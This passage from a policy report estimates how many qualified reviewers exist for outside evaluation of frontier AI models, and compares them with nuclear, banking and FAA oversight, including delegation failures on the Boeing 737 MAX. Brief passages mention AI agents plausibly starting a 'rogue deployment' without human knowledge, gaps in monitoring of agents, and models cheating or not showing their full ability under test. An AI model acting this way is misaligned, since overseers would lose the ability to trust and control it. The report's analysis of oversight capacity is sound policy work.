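Small evaluators spend more per person on security because the costs do not rise in proportion to the number of reviewers. If an evaluator needed $1 million a year for a security lead, an engineer, consultants and audits, METR would spend $40,000 for each of its 25 technical staff, while an evaluator with five technical staff would spend $200,000 each. A university lab might not be able to afford it at all.

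Some tests also require dangerous information that the evaluator must protect. The evaluation company EquiStamp, for example, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To do so responsibly, it would have to buy details of serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Anyone who stole the details from EquiStamp could use them in real attacks.

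Every additional evaluator is another organisation that could leak developers' secrets, so developers have a reason to prefer a few large ones. But relying on a few is also risky, because if METR had to shut down access to sensitive data again, its work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could stop at the same time.

Smaller evaluators could take part by working on the developer's equipment, as METR's six staff do at Anthropic. A small team of biologists could then do a review without building secure systems of its own. But the developer might be able to see which files the reviewers open and what they write, so the agreement would need to protect their private notes and messages.

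### From headcount to usable reviewers

The table shows the biologist's estimated wait for her first finding if the review needed a clearance and the steps ran one after another.

| Step | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 12 | Assumed |
| Agreement with the developer | 9 | Time from Altman's pledge to OpenAI's first agreements |
| Testing | 4 | The EU Code's 20 business days |
| Writing, company review and redactions | 2 | Assumed |
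| **Total** | **27** | |

At its recent pace, Anthropic would release three or four models in 27 weeks, each better than its previous best. The biologist would need only 15 weeks if she didn't need the clearance, but 51 weeks, almost a year, if she needed a higher one that took 36 weeks. She could build tests and study public models while she waited. Her second review should be much quicker, because she would already have her clearance and perhaps a standing agreement with the developer.

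The number of people available for a particular review is:

**usable reviewers = headcount × share cleared × share admitted × share given enough time**

The table starts with 100 qualified reviewers. Each percentage is an assumption and applies only to the people left after the previous step.

| | Unclassified model test | Test that needs secret information | Review inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
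| Qualified reviewers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cleared, if necessary | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Admitted by the developer | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Given enough time and computing | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| **Usable reviewers** | **30** | **9** | **12** |

The middle column may underestimate the number of usable reviewers, because many cleared reviewers work for national institutes, which already have agreements with the largest developers. If developers admitted 90% of the cleared reviewers, 13 or 14 would be usable instead of nine. The last column has the lowest admission rate because developers choose only a few people for each embedded team.

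In the first column, 30 of the 60 people to whom the developer grants access lack enough time or computing power to reach a sound finding. If developers gave all of them enough, the number of usable reviewers would double to 60 without training anyone new. Training alone would have to raise the headcount from 100 to 200 to achieve the same result, which would take about five years at 15% annual growth.

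## How far reviewer capacity falls short

Qualified reviewers in national institutes, independent evaluators and universities could supply about 150,000 reviewer-hours a year (range: about 70,000 to 230,000). That would be enough to test every major US release for four kinds of risk at the pace of releases in the year to June 2026, but too little for a deep review of every new model if developers produce one a month. Reviewers can currently use only a fraction of these hours because developers give them too little access.

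### The hours available

The calculation starts with the number of people who can lead a review and adds two colleagues for each, because three people carried out the Hugging Face investigation. Staff at the institutes and evaluators are assumed to spend half of a 1,600-hour year on reviews, and academics a tenth. The first, second and fifth rows show the estimates for each group, with their midpoints, and the other rows are calculated from these figures and assumptions.

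| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads at the UK and US institutes | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Leads at independent evaluators | 13 | 28 | 43 |
| Full-time reviewers (three per lead) | 84 | 174 | 264 |
| Their review hours (800 each) | 67,200 | 139,200 | 211,200 |
| Leads at universities | 9 | 27 | 45 |
| Academic reviewers (three per lead) | 27 | 81 | 135 |
| Their review hours (160 each) | 4,320 | 12,960 | 21,600 |
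| **Total hours a year** | **71,520** | **152,160** | **232,800** |
| Light reviews, at 120 hours | 596 | 1,268 | 1,940 |
| *or* standard reviews, at 480 hours | 149 | 317 | 485 |
| *or* deep reviews, at 4,100 hours | 17 | 37 | 56 |

METR's record suggests these totals are optimistic. At 800 hours each, its 25 technical staff would have 20,000 hours a year, enough for 41 standard reviews. METR published ten reviews in about eight months, a rate of 15 a year. Some were much larger than a standard review, but METR's staff may also spend less than half their time on reviews. If the whole pool fell short of the formula by the same proportion, it would complete about 115 standard reviews a year instead of 317.

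### The scarcest specialism sets the limit

Testing one model for all four of the EU Code's risks takes four standard reviews. The middle estimate of 317 reviews would therefore cover 79 models, but only if the reviewers' skills were spread evenly across the four risks.

They are not, because independent evaluators mostly cover loss of control and none of the ten specialises in harmful manipulation. If the leads at the two institutes and the universities are divided evenly among the risks, the middle estimate for manipulation is 7.5 government leads and 6.5 academics. Their capacity is:

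1. 7.5 government leads × 800 hours = 6,000 hours
2. 6.5 academic leads × 160 hours = 1,040 hours
3. 7,040 hours ÷ 160 hours of a lead's time per standard review = 44 reviews a year

The pool can therefore test 44 models a year for all four risks, with a range of 22 to 66. It could do about 141 loss-of-control reviews, but 97 of them would not help a developer still waiting for a manipulation test.

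Deep reviews are even more constrained. If everyone on the team had to specialise in manipulation, the pool could complete about five a year.

The even split is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the two institutes had only two manipulation leads between them, the limit would fall to 16 models a year, fewer than the 18 releases counted in the year to June 2026. Universities could probably raise this limit most cheaply because they employ psychologists.

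### Five developers at four speeds

Suppose each of five developers produces a new model generation every year, quarter, month or week. These rates are assumptions for testing the reviewer pool, not forecasts. The counted releases averaged 3.6 per developer in a year, which is closest to the quarterly column.

Each cell gives the reviewer-hours needed in a year and, in brackets, their share of the pool's 152,160 hours.

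| Review of each generation | Yearly (5) | Quarterly (20) | Monthly (60) | Weekly (260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 600 (0.4%) | 2,400 (2%) | 7,200 (5%) | 31,200 (21%) |
| Standard, one risk | 2,400 (2%) | 9,600 (6%) | 28,800 (19%) | 124,800 (82%) |
| Standard, all four risks | 9,600 (6%) | 38,400 (25%) | 115,200 (76%) | 499,200 (328%) |
| Deep | 20,500 (13%) | 82,000 (54%) | 246,000 (162%) | 1,066,000 (701%) |

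If new model generations arrive yearly, even the low capacity estimate of 71,520 hours is enough to review them at every depth. If they arrive quarterly, the low estimate is too small for deep reviews. Monthly deep reviews would need slightly more hours than the high estimate. Weekly deep reviews would need about 1,140 more full-time reviewers, which is more than six times the 174 in the middle estimate.

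Testing monthly generations for all four risks would take only 76% of the pool's hours, but the pool has too few manipulation specialists. It can do about 44 of the 60 manipulation reviews that the testing would require.

The shortfall is worse when developers release models close together. About 11 of the government's manipulation reviewers would be working on reviews at any one time, and academics would add the equivalent of two more, which is enough for four teams of three. If all five developers released a model in the same month, one model would have to wait or go untested, even if the teams had spare time later in the year.

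#### With today's access

The previous section assumed that 30 in 100 qualified reviewers could complete an unclassified model test and 12 in 100 could complete a review inside a company. If hours fall in the same proportion, the pool has about 45,600 hours for model tests or 18,300 for company reviews.

Testing quarterly generations for all four risks would then take 84% of the usable hours. The pool could test at most 13 models for manipulation, down from 44 and below the 20 that quarterly generations require. The pool could complete four deep reviews a year, one short of a yearly review for each of the five developers.

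The figure for company reviews is in line with existing arrangements. If METR's six people at Anthropic worked on nothing else, they would supply 9,600 hours a year. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI adds about 4,100 hours, for a total of about 13,700.

### Why more reviewers cannot keep a slow review current

Even with unlimited reviewers, a four-month deep review would span about 17 weekly generations, so the developer would have replaced the first model long before the team reported on it. A standard review over the Code's 20 business days would span four weekly generations or about one monthly generation.

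If five developers each released a model every week, and each model received a deep review lasting 17 weeks, 85 reviews would be under way at any time. With six people on each, the reviews would occupy 510 people full time. Even then, the developer would have released 17 newer models by the time each review finished.

Larger teams can shorten a review, but only up to a point. Suppose seven of its 17 weeks go to long test runs, waiting for the company's answers and agreeing redactions. Doubling the team might halve the other ten weeks and cut the total to 12, but adding more reviewers could not bring it below seven.

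Even reviews of documents can take months. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on 8 May, at least nine weeks after the report, according to its *Featured Research* page. Its earlier review of a pilot report from summer 2025 came out on 28 October.

How much a delay matters depends on what is being reviewed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They recommend periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A four-month review of how a company decides whether to release a model may stay accurate for a year, while a test of what the model can do may be out of date before publication.

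### Splitting the work and reviewing only changes

Dividing a deep review among several teams could shorten it. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI covers four claims, so four teams of six could in principle examine one each and finish in about a month. This would take roughly the same number of hours, plus some for coordination, but it would need 24 people at once instead of six, and the developer would have to admit them all. The finding would still be four weekly generations old.

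Reviewing only what has changed saves far more. Each developer could have one deep review a year and a light review of each new generation. For five developers releasing weekly, that comes to:

1. 5 deep reviews × 4,100 hours = 20,500 hours
2. 260 light reviews × 120 hours = 31,200 hours
3. Total = 51,700 hours, or 34% of the pool

Weekly light reviews would take less than a twentieth of the 1,066,000 hours that weekly deep reviews would take. Three people can complete a 120-hour light review in a week, so 15 people working continuously could keep up with all five developers. But a light review covers only one narrow question. Asking one question about each of the four risks would bring the total to 145,300 hours, or 95% of the reviewer pool's hours, leaving almost no time for incidents.

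A light review can still find problems. In its one-person exercise at Anthropic, METR (2026) found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report, and the company has since fixed some of them.

Reviewers can also miss a large change that builds up through small ones. Suppose each weekly model scores half a point higher than the last on Epoch's capability index. No week's change would look important, but after 17 weeks the gain would be 8.5 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full review, rather than the one just before it.

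Reviewers also need a reliable account of what changed. If the developer writes it, reviewers may never look at a change the developer considered harmless. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the assumptions behind every finding and having the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also propose reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. A new training method could then cancel an earlier finding and trigger a full review, but only if someone outside the company could see that the method had changed.

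### How other oversight bodies are staffed

#### Scaling up from other industries

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes, including aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity. They argue that a public body's capacity should grow with the industry's risk, size and concentration in a few firms. They expect a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU to need hundreds of public employees for auditing if all three stay high for advanced AI.

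They estimated how many US government staff do this work in each industry, divided that number by the industry's revenue, and scaled the result to the 2024 size of the US generative AI industry, $25 billion.

| Industry | US public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | under 30 | 250 to 400 |
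| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | under 30 |
| Accounting, telecoms devices | under 30 | under 30 |

To match even the medical-device ratio, the US centre at NIST would need roughly three to ten times its 20 to 30 employees.

The low numbers at the bottom of the table come from industries where private firms do most of the auditing and the government mainly oversees them. Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or experts they appoint, to handle tests that involve national security or deep access to a model. They would leave most governance and security audits, along with standard benchmarks, to private auditors under public oversight. The government would therefore need hundreds of staff because it would do the most sensitive work itself.

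Revenue is a poor measure of how much there is to review. If AI revenue quadrupled to $100 billion, the estimate based on aviation would rise to between 2,400 and 3,600 people, even if the same five developers released the same number of models. Stein and colleagues call their estimate simplistic for a similar reason. Their study describes how governments staff these regimes but does not measure whether the regimes work.

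The longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), gives a second estimate, based on how many people it takes to audit one model or major update. Eleven experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated that experiments on how people interact with a model took fewer than five people for a month at the time, or under 800 hours. This is consistent with the range of 150 to 1,000 hours for a standard review.

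The experts estimated that in one to three years, assuming high risk, each of four intensive kinds of test would need 10 to 100 people for a month. That is 6,400 to 64,000 hours per model, compared with 1,920 for four standard reviews. Even at the low end, the 18 releases in the year to June 2026 would have taken 115,200 hours, three-quarters of the pool. There were only eleven experts, and they stressed that their numbers were very uncertain. But their answers suggest that 480 hours per standard review is closer to what reviewers now manage than to what a serious risk would justify.

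#### Resident nuclear inspectors

The US had 55 operating nuclear plants in January 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General (2026). The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, or at least 110 in total. At the same ratio, five AI developers would need only ten inspectors, and METR already has six people at Anthropic.

Nuclear inspection also takes a modest number of hours. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) puts routine inspection of a typical site at 2,018 hours a year, about half the hours of a deep review. At that rate, inspecting five AI developers would take about 10,000 hours a year, or 7% of the pool. The NRC's largest engineering inspection took 490 hours, almost the same as a standard review, and each site had one every four years.

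The NRC is now reducing inspection hours. The staff paper proposed 1,245 hours a site, and NRC (2026) announced in March that it had adopted changes that would cut routine inspection by an estimated 38% while keeping the two resident inspectors. It also made a 175-hour annual engineering inspection triennial, which saves about 117 hours a year at each site, according to an NRC presentation.

NRC staff justified the reductions with 25 years of records, which showed that the yearly number of events that could have led towards a serious accident had fallen by about 60% and emergency shutdowns by roughly half. They also noted that plant operators now tend to preserve existing designs rather than modify them. Frontier models have no comparable safety record, and developers replace them within months. The NRC's figures therefore show how little inspection a well-understood technology can need,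 and frontier AI will probably need more per company.

Even with that record, the NRC staff warned that less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of trouble, and that the agency might miss some hidden defects without large team inspections. Reviewers who replaced full reviews of a model with short checks would face the same risks.

#### Bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has 3,138 employees, 66% of whom are examiners (OCC, 2026). That is about 2,070 people, or 12 times the 174 full-time reviewers in the middle estimate. Its budget authority of $1.387 billion is nearly 140 times the US centre's yearly budget. The OCC shows that a government can build a large technical inspection workforce in a field where the private sector pays well. These ratios do not show how many AI reviewers a government needs, because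 the OCC supervises far more than five companies.

Bank supervision may be more useful as a model for dividing the work than as a guide to headcount. For eight of the largest US banks, the Federal Reserve assigns each a dedicated team and runs five programmes that cover subjects such as capital and liquidity across all eight. AI reviewers could work similarly, with two or three generalists inside each developer and biologists and manipulation specialists moving between companies. That would make good use of the scarcest people, but some evaluators and companies have discussed a ban on working inside two developers at once, which would rule it out.

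### Is the shortage overstated?

Freedman and Hadfield argue that outside review does not lack technical talent. Kevin Werbach, who directs the Accountable AI Lab at the Wharton business school, is less confident and told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now". There are good reasons to think the largest numbers in the cadence table exaggerate the need, and the same working values can be used to test them.

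The first is that there are few developers. Some legal demand, such as the Illinois audits, grows with the number of companies, regardless of what they release. If each audit needed as much technical work as one standard review, five audits would take only 2,400 hours a year. Developers will also have to publish summaries of those audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

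Successive models are also often similar, and the EU's Code already lets a developer skip outside tests of a model that is as safe as one it has fully assessed. The NRC staff propose something comparable for operators of several nuclear plants. If a company has centralised its emergency planning, inspectors would examine the shared part once instead of at every site.

A company-level review can cover many models. METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that AI agents inside four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. That conclusion did not depend on a particular model release.

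The table tests these arguments on the 18 releases counted in the year to June 2026. The second row is based on the assumption that half of them were similar enough to their predecessors to need only a light review.

| Plan for five developers | Hours a year | Share of middle estimate | Share of low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 18 releases for four risks | 34,560 | 23% | 48% |
| Test nine releases for four risks, light review of the other nine | 18,360 | 12% | 26% |
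| Deep company-level review every six months | 41,000 | 27% | 57% |
| Deep company-level reviews, plus a light review of all 18 releases | 43,160 | 28% | 60% |

The sceptics are right about total hours, because each plan would fit within even the low estimate of the hours the current pool can supply. Reviewing companies twice a year and checking each release briefly would take less than a third of the middle estimate, leaving time to investigate incidents.

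The argument is weaker for individual specialisms. With today's access, the pool of reviewers can test about 13 models a year for harmful manipulation, enough for the nine releases in the second plan but not the 18 in the first. A company-level review would not make up the shortfall unless its team included people who could do those tests.

Company-level reviews also depend most on access. Ten deep reviews a year need 41,000 hours of work inside companies, but reviewers currently have access for about 18,300. All ten would be possible if developers admitted enough reviewers to raise the usable share of the pool from 12% to 27%.

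## Delegated review in aviation certification as a model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets private people and companies, called designees, make many safety findings on its behalf, so it can cover far more work than its own staff could do. The same arrangement could let a few government specialists cover many more AI reviews, but only if the designees came from outside the existing pool of reviewers. The most obvious candidates are the developers' own staff, but two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX show what can go wrong when a company's employees act for its regulator.

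### How the FAA delegates a finding

A finding is a formal decision that something meets a requirement. Suppose a manufacturer redesigns the cargo door of an airliner, and the rules say how much force the latch must withstand. In simplified form, the finding on the latch goes like this:

1. The manufacturer lists the requirements that apply to the door. It proposes how to show that the door meets each one, and which findings designees should make.
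2. The FAA decides which findings to delegate and which to keep.
3. The manufacturer's engineers test the latch and write up the results.
4. A designee checks the evidence and, if it is good enough, finds on the FAA's behalf that the latch complies.
5. The FAA reviews the designee's work, looking hardest where the risk is highest, and then approves the design as a whole by issuing a type certificate.

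The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk matters and stay directly involved in anything safety-critical or new, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA also remains responsible for the safety of the design, no matter who made the individual findings.

Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. A designee can issue that too.

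### Individual designees and company units

US law allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and inspections to a "qualified private person", as the FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains. The FAA's list of designees includes doctors who examine pilots and people who test parachute riggers. The designee closest to an AI reviewer is the designated engineering representative, an individual engineer who checks designs and test data. These engineers need initial and recurrent training, according to the FAA's *Engineering Designee Training Program Information (DER & ODA UM)*.

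There are thousands of designated engineering representatives (DERs), and one can do in weeks what might take the FAA months, according to *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, a blog post by the consultancy JDA Solutions.

The other kind of designee is an organisation. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company sets up a unit of its own employees to act for the FAA. The FAA's *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations* describes eight types, which cover manufacturing, repairs, airlines and the certification of pilots and other aviation staff.

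The FAA expert panel's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, a 2024 review that Congress ordered, sets out the main conditions. The company needs enough facilities, staff and relevant experience. It must give the unit's members enough authority and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. When a member makes a finding, she is legally distinct from the company that pays her and must act independently of it.

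A qualified company isn't entitled to an ODA, which the FAA's *AC ODA Policy External FAQs* (2026) calls "a privilege, not a right". The FAA may grant one if it needs to delegate the work, and it can take back all or part of the authority.

The two systems differ most in supervision. An individual designee may work with the same FAA engineers for years, which lets the engineers judge how far to trust her. Under an ODA, the FAA supervises the organisation, which supervises its own people. In 2012 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that ODAs had significantly reduced the FAA's role in approving the individuals who do the work.

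The FAA is nevertheless moving further towards ODAs. Under an order it issued in October 2025, a company that applies for one should expect to use far fewer individual designees for the same functions. *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), from the aviation trade association NATA, quotes the FAA as saying that managing organisations takes less of its effort than managing many individuals. This does save effort, but FAA engineers lose contact with the people who make the findings.

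### How far the FAA's staff stretch

The figures below for delegated work are from the House committee, which took them from the inspector general. The size of Boeing's unit in 2024 is from the expert panel. The 2020 ratio is less reliable because it comes from a pilots' forum thread about one of the inspector general's reports.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| 737 MAX certification activities delegated to Boeing in 2013 | 28 of 87 (32%) |
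| The same in November 2016, four months before certification | 79 of 91 (87%) |
| Certification activities that four US manufacturers approved for their own aircraft in 2018 | about 94% |
| People in Boeing's ODA unit in 2024 | over 1,000 |
| FAA overseers and Boeing unit members in 2020 | 42 and 1,500 (one to about 36) |

In that thread, *Inspector General report says Boeing shielded key 737 Max details from FAA*, Dave Therhino (2020) points out that FAA staff do not directly supervise the unit's members, so the ratio does not mean that each overseer manages 36 people. A later post calls the ratio somewhat misleading because the 1,500 worked across the whole company, only a fraction were involved with the MAX, and many did routine inspections and paperwork that took little judgement. The percentages have a similar weakness, since they count a simple check and a difficult safety assessment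 as one activity each.

Regulators delegate partly because they lack staff. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that the FAA did not have enough people to review new Boeing designs fully. But regulators still need staff with enough expertise to supervise the experts they delegate to. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing* describes difficulty in recruiting, training and keeping inspectors. The Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Safety* (2020) found that the FAA did not regularly check whether its inspectors and engineers as a group lacked needed skills.

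### What failed on the 737 MAX

A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Investigators identified new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), as a factor in both crashes. A fault in a single sensor could cause MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down.

The House committee found several cases in which Boeing's designees had important safety information but did not give it to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Some had raised their concerns inside Boeing instead. The designees may have done everything their role required, even though the FAA did not get the information it needed.

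In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the designees said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA had already found that employees who were supposed to represent it were representing Boeing. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its unit would not advocate for the company. The payment was small for a company whose gross profit reached nearly $20 billion in 2018.

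The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's February 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. One cause was inadequate FAA guidance on new technology in existing aircraft models. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, so much of the design looked familiar.

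AI reviewers face the same difficulty when a developer presents a new model as a small update. The EU Code's exemption for such models depends on someone noticing any important change.

#### Was delegation to blame?

The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, concludes that excessive delegation eroded the FAA's oversight and public safety. The inspector general agreed that Boeing's unit was not independent enough, but found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This weakens the argument that the FAA's own engineers would have caught the problem if they had made every finding under the same guidance.

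The FAA's own reviewers have also missed serious faults. After batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787 in 2013, accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had left out the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA's reviewers hadn't noticed. In two other cases, one of them on the MAX, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, so having more government engineers would not have helped.

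Heavy delegation has coexisted with very safe flying. The FAA has relied on designees for more than 50 years, and only one passenger died on a US airline between 2010 and 2018. Defenders of delegation can cite this record, but it also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, so it is not evidence that delegation makes flying safer. The committee says this success made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

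### Reform and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must approve each new member of a company's unit. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will respond to that feature. The Act also allows larger fines for pressuring unit members, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

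The pressure did not stop at once. In a 2021 letter, the FAA wrote that 35% of surveyed Boeing inspectors described an environment that did not support independence, according to American Machinist's *FAA Renews Concern for Boeing’s Safety Oversight*. That is close to the 39% in the 2016 survey, though that survey asked different questions.

Boeing has since separated the unit's management from its design engineers and appointed a neutral adviser for members with concerns. The expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, thought the new structure gave managers fewer chances to interfere or retaliate. But retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the ranking that determines who loses work first in a downturn.

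The panel also found that the unit had enough people but was losing experience. Many senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic, and those who remained had more findings to make and less time to train others. A large pool of designees can therefore be short of experienced people, just as a small pool of AI reviewers can. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

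More inspections have not always solved the problem either. The FAA exceeded its minimum number of audits of 737 and 787 production between 2021 and 2023. The inspector general still questioned whether those audits could confirm that Boeing was following the rules, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024).

#### Taking authority away and giving it back

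The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems. The Boeing unit that issued them kept its other functions. Boeing regained limited authority to issue certificates on 29 September 2025, according to Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026). Boeing and the FAA then issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) said that its findings on production quality were comparable to Boeing's. Boeing regained the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft on 20 July 2026.

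This was a sensible test because it compared the designees with the regulator on the same kind of aircraft, but it had two limits. Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing results, so they may have been unusually careful. The test also covered airworthiness certificates, which come at the end of production, when inspectors check a finished aircraft against an approved design. The MCAS failure was in approving the design, which takes far more judgement, so comparable results on certificates are weak evidence about design approval.

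### Who could act for an AI regulator

An AI regulator could delegate review to an evaluation organisation such as METR, to individual academics, or to a unit of the developer's own staff. Whether delegation adds any capacity depends on which of these the regulator appoints.

Suppose an official spends one hour supervising for every ten hours that designees spend on a review. A standard review takes 480 hours, so supervising it takes 48. The official can supervise ten reviews in the time she would need to do one herself.

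If the designees come from the existing pool, however, delegation adds no reviewers. Evaluators and academics would do the same reviews as before, and officials would spend another 48 hours on each, which would reduce the middle estimate from 317 standard reviews a year to 288. Delegation might still be worthwhile, since it could give evaluators a legal right of access and give their findings official force. It would also let a government with few technical staff use experts employed elsewhere.

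If developers' own staff acted as designees, external and government reviewers would only need to supervise them. The scarcest specialists, those who can lead a review of harmful manipulation, have about 7,040 hours a year between them, enough to lead 44 standard reviews. If they supervised developers' staff instead, the number of reviews they could cover would depend on how much supervision each one needed.

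The table applies the middle capacity estimate to three assumed levels of supervision. In the last column, a lead does all the supervising.

| Supervision, as a share of review hours | Supervision hours per review | All standard reviews, if designees come from the existing pool | Manipulation reviews, if designees are developers' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 0 | 317 | 44 |
| 10% | 48 | 288 | 146 |
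| 25% | 120 | 253 | 58 |
| 50% | 240 | 211 | 29 |

A lead does a third of the work in an ordinary manipulation review, but she must do all of the supervision when the review is delegated. Even if supervision takes just 10% of a review's hours, delegation therefore only increases the number of reviews she can cover about threefold. If supervision takes more than a third of the hours, delegation reduces that number.

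Supervision in AI would probably cost well over 10% at first. An FAA engineer can compare a latch test with a written requirement, but an official supervising an AI test has few agreed standards for judging whether the tester tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability, or whether the model cheated. The cost should fall if such standards develop and the official gets to know the designees.

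Findings by developers' staff would come from internal tests under government supervision, not from outside reviews. Supervision would improve on internal testing alone, but a developer could hardly present the findings as the work of independent evaluators under the EU Code. The staff would also have stronger conflicts of interest than most aviation designees, since many own shares whose value could depend on a release.

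### What an AI regulator could delegate

The FAA delegates work that is low-risk and well understood. An AI regulator following the same rule would delegate less than the FAA does, because so much of the field is new. The table applies the rule to six questions from an AI review. The division between delegated and retained questions is this report's own suggestion.

| Question | Who could decide | Reason |
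|---|---|---|
| Is the tested model the one the developer will release? | Developer's unit | Records can settle it |
| Did a standard set of questions run correctly? | Developer's unit | An official can rerun part of it |
| Do the filters stop a list of known attacks? | Developer's unit | An official can repeat the attacks |
| Did the tests bring out the model's full ability? | Outside designee | A developer gains by stopping early |
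| Does a new training method create a new risk? | Regulator | It is new and may be critical |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Regulator | The public bears the risk |

Junior staff and software can already do the first three tasks fairly quickly, so delegating them would save less expert time than one might expect from their number. The judgements that take a lot of expert time are mostly in the last three rows.

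A regulator would also have to stop the list of delegated findings from growing. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the share of certification activities that were delegated rose from about a third to nearly nine-tenths in three years. An understaffed agency will be tempted to delegate more findings, particularly just before a release. A law could specify which findings the regulator may never delegate.

#### What the regulator must still be able to check

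The regulator needs its own access to the model, the complete logs, and enough computing power to repeat a test. If the regulator sees only the designee's summary, it can check whether the summary is consistent but not whether it is true.

It also has to choose well which findings to repeat. If one of a hundred findings is wrong and an official repeats ten at random, she has a one-in-ten chance of catching it. She will do better by concentrating on findings that are new, that would do the most harm if wrong, or that a designee made under time pressure. To identify them, she needs a full account of what changed in the model, which the FAA lacked with MCAS.

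Designees should have a duty to report anything important they learn, even outside the finding they were asked to make, and they need to be able to do so without the company's permission. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo, by contrast, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved.

A regulator that uses company staff would also need some control over their appointment, pay and dismissal. If a company dismissed a designee and the two disagreed about the reason, as OpenAI and its three fired safety employees did, the regulator would need the power to investigate before the dismissal took effect. Otherwise, other designees might conclude that reporting some problems could get them dismissed.

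Finally, for each kind of risk, the regulator needs at least one person who can judge it. By the earlier estimate, the US centre at NIST has between two and nine people able to lead a review. Five such people could supervise 83 standard reviews a year at 10%, more than the 72 needed to test all 18 releases for four risks. But if none of the five understood harmful manipulation, nobody could properly supervise the 18 reviews that test for it.

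### AI proposals that resemble aviation's system

*Certified Safe* borrows most directly from aviation. It proposes government approval of frontier models based on the FAA's type certification, with approval gates between the stages of a model's development. One argument for it is that only the most expensive models carry large-scale risk, so the regulator would have few to certify. The number of models would be small, but each would need findings at several gates, and the year to June 2026 brought 18 releases that beat their developer's previous best. Adopting type certification without the FAA's designees would therefore require a much larger government staff.

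Some laws and bills instead copy aviation's practice of delegating review. California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations, which would be closer to outside designees than to Boeing's in-house unit. The European Commission can already appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, much as the FAA appoints individual engineers. All of these arrangements would draw mainly on the existing pool of qualified reviewers, at least at first.

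A rival proposal would have a self-regulatory organisation write and enforce rules for all frontier developers, as well as make findings, under a government supervisor. Developers could appeal the organisation's decisions to the supervisor and then to a federal court. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US securities brokers. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the executive branch was actively considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI.

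Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to write stifling rules. The Lawfare article replies that every form of regulation runs these risks, and that careful design of the body's governance and its relationship with the supervisor can limit them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier AI, but it questions copying FINRA directly.

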